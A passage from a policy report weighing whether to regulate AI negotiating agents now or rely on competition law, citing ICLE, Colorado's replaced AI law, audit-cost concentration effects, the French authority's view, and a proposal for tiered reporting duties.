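ICLE argues that detailed rules could discourage experiments with new products while the market is still forming. Regulators would have to predict which companies will become powerful and how people will use their agents, and they could easily be wrong. Competition law works more slowly, but its broad standards can adapt to conduct that nobody foresaw. The European Commission is also cautious and considers that the Digital Markets Act needs no amendment for now.

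Colorado's experience gives the critics some support. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. Companies that prepared for the first law may have wasted part of that work.

Rules can also increase concentration. If every provider had to pay $1 million a year for audits, the cost would be 10 cents per client for a company with 10 million clients and $10 per client for one with 100,000. The smaller provider might close or sell itself to a larger one, which would make capture more correlated. Regulators could reduce this risk by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by exempting small providers from the most expensive requirements, although an exemption could leave their clients less protected.

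The French authority takes a middle position. It wants regulators to enforce existing laws fully and to try guidance and other non-binding measures before new legislation. It thinks any new legislation should come from the European Union. Most of those it consulted also preferred stable rules, but many of them would have to comply with any new ones, so their preference is weak evidence that existing law is enough.

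Waiting is also risky, because lock-in may raise c each year. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this with smartphones, where it took several years, privacy scandals and FTC action before Apple and Google let users control what apps could collect. Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a temporary leader can do lasting damage, so rapid changes of market leader are not enough protection.

ICLE concedes that new gatekeepers could become entrenched if governments wait too long. A law could address this by first requiring large providers to report how many negotiations their delegates handled and how much those negotiations were worth. Heavier duties would apply only above a set value. Ordinary shopping assistants could then keep developing with few new restrictions, while a provider whose delegates negotiated a large share of a country's leases or wages would have to meet stricter standards.
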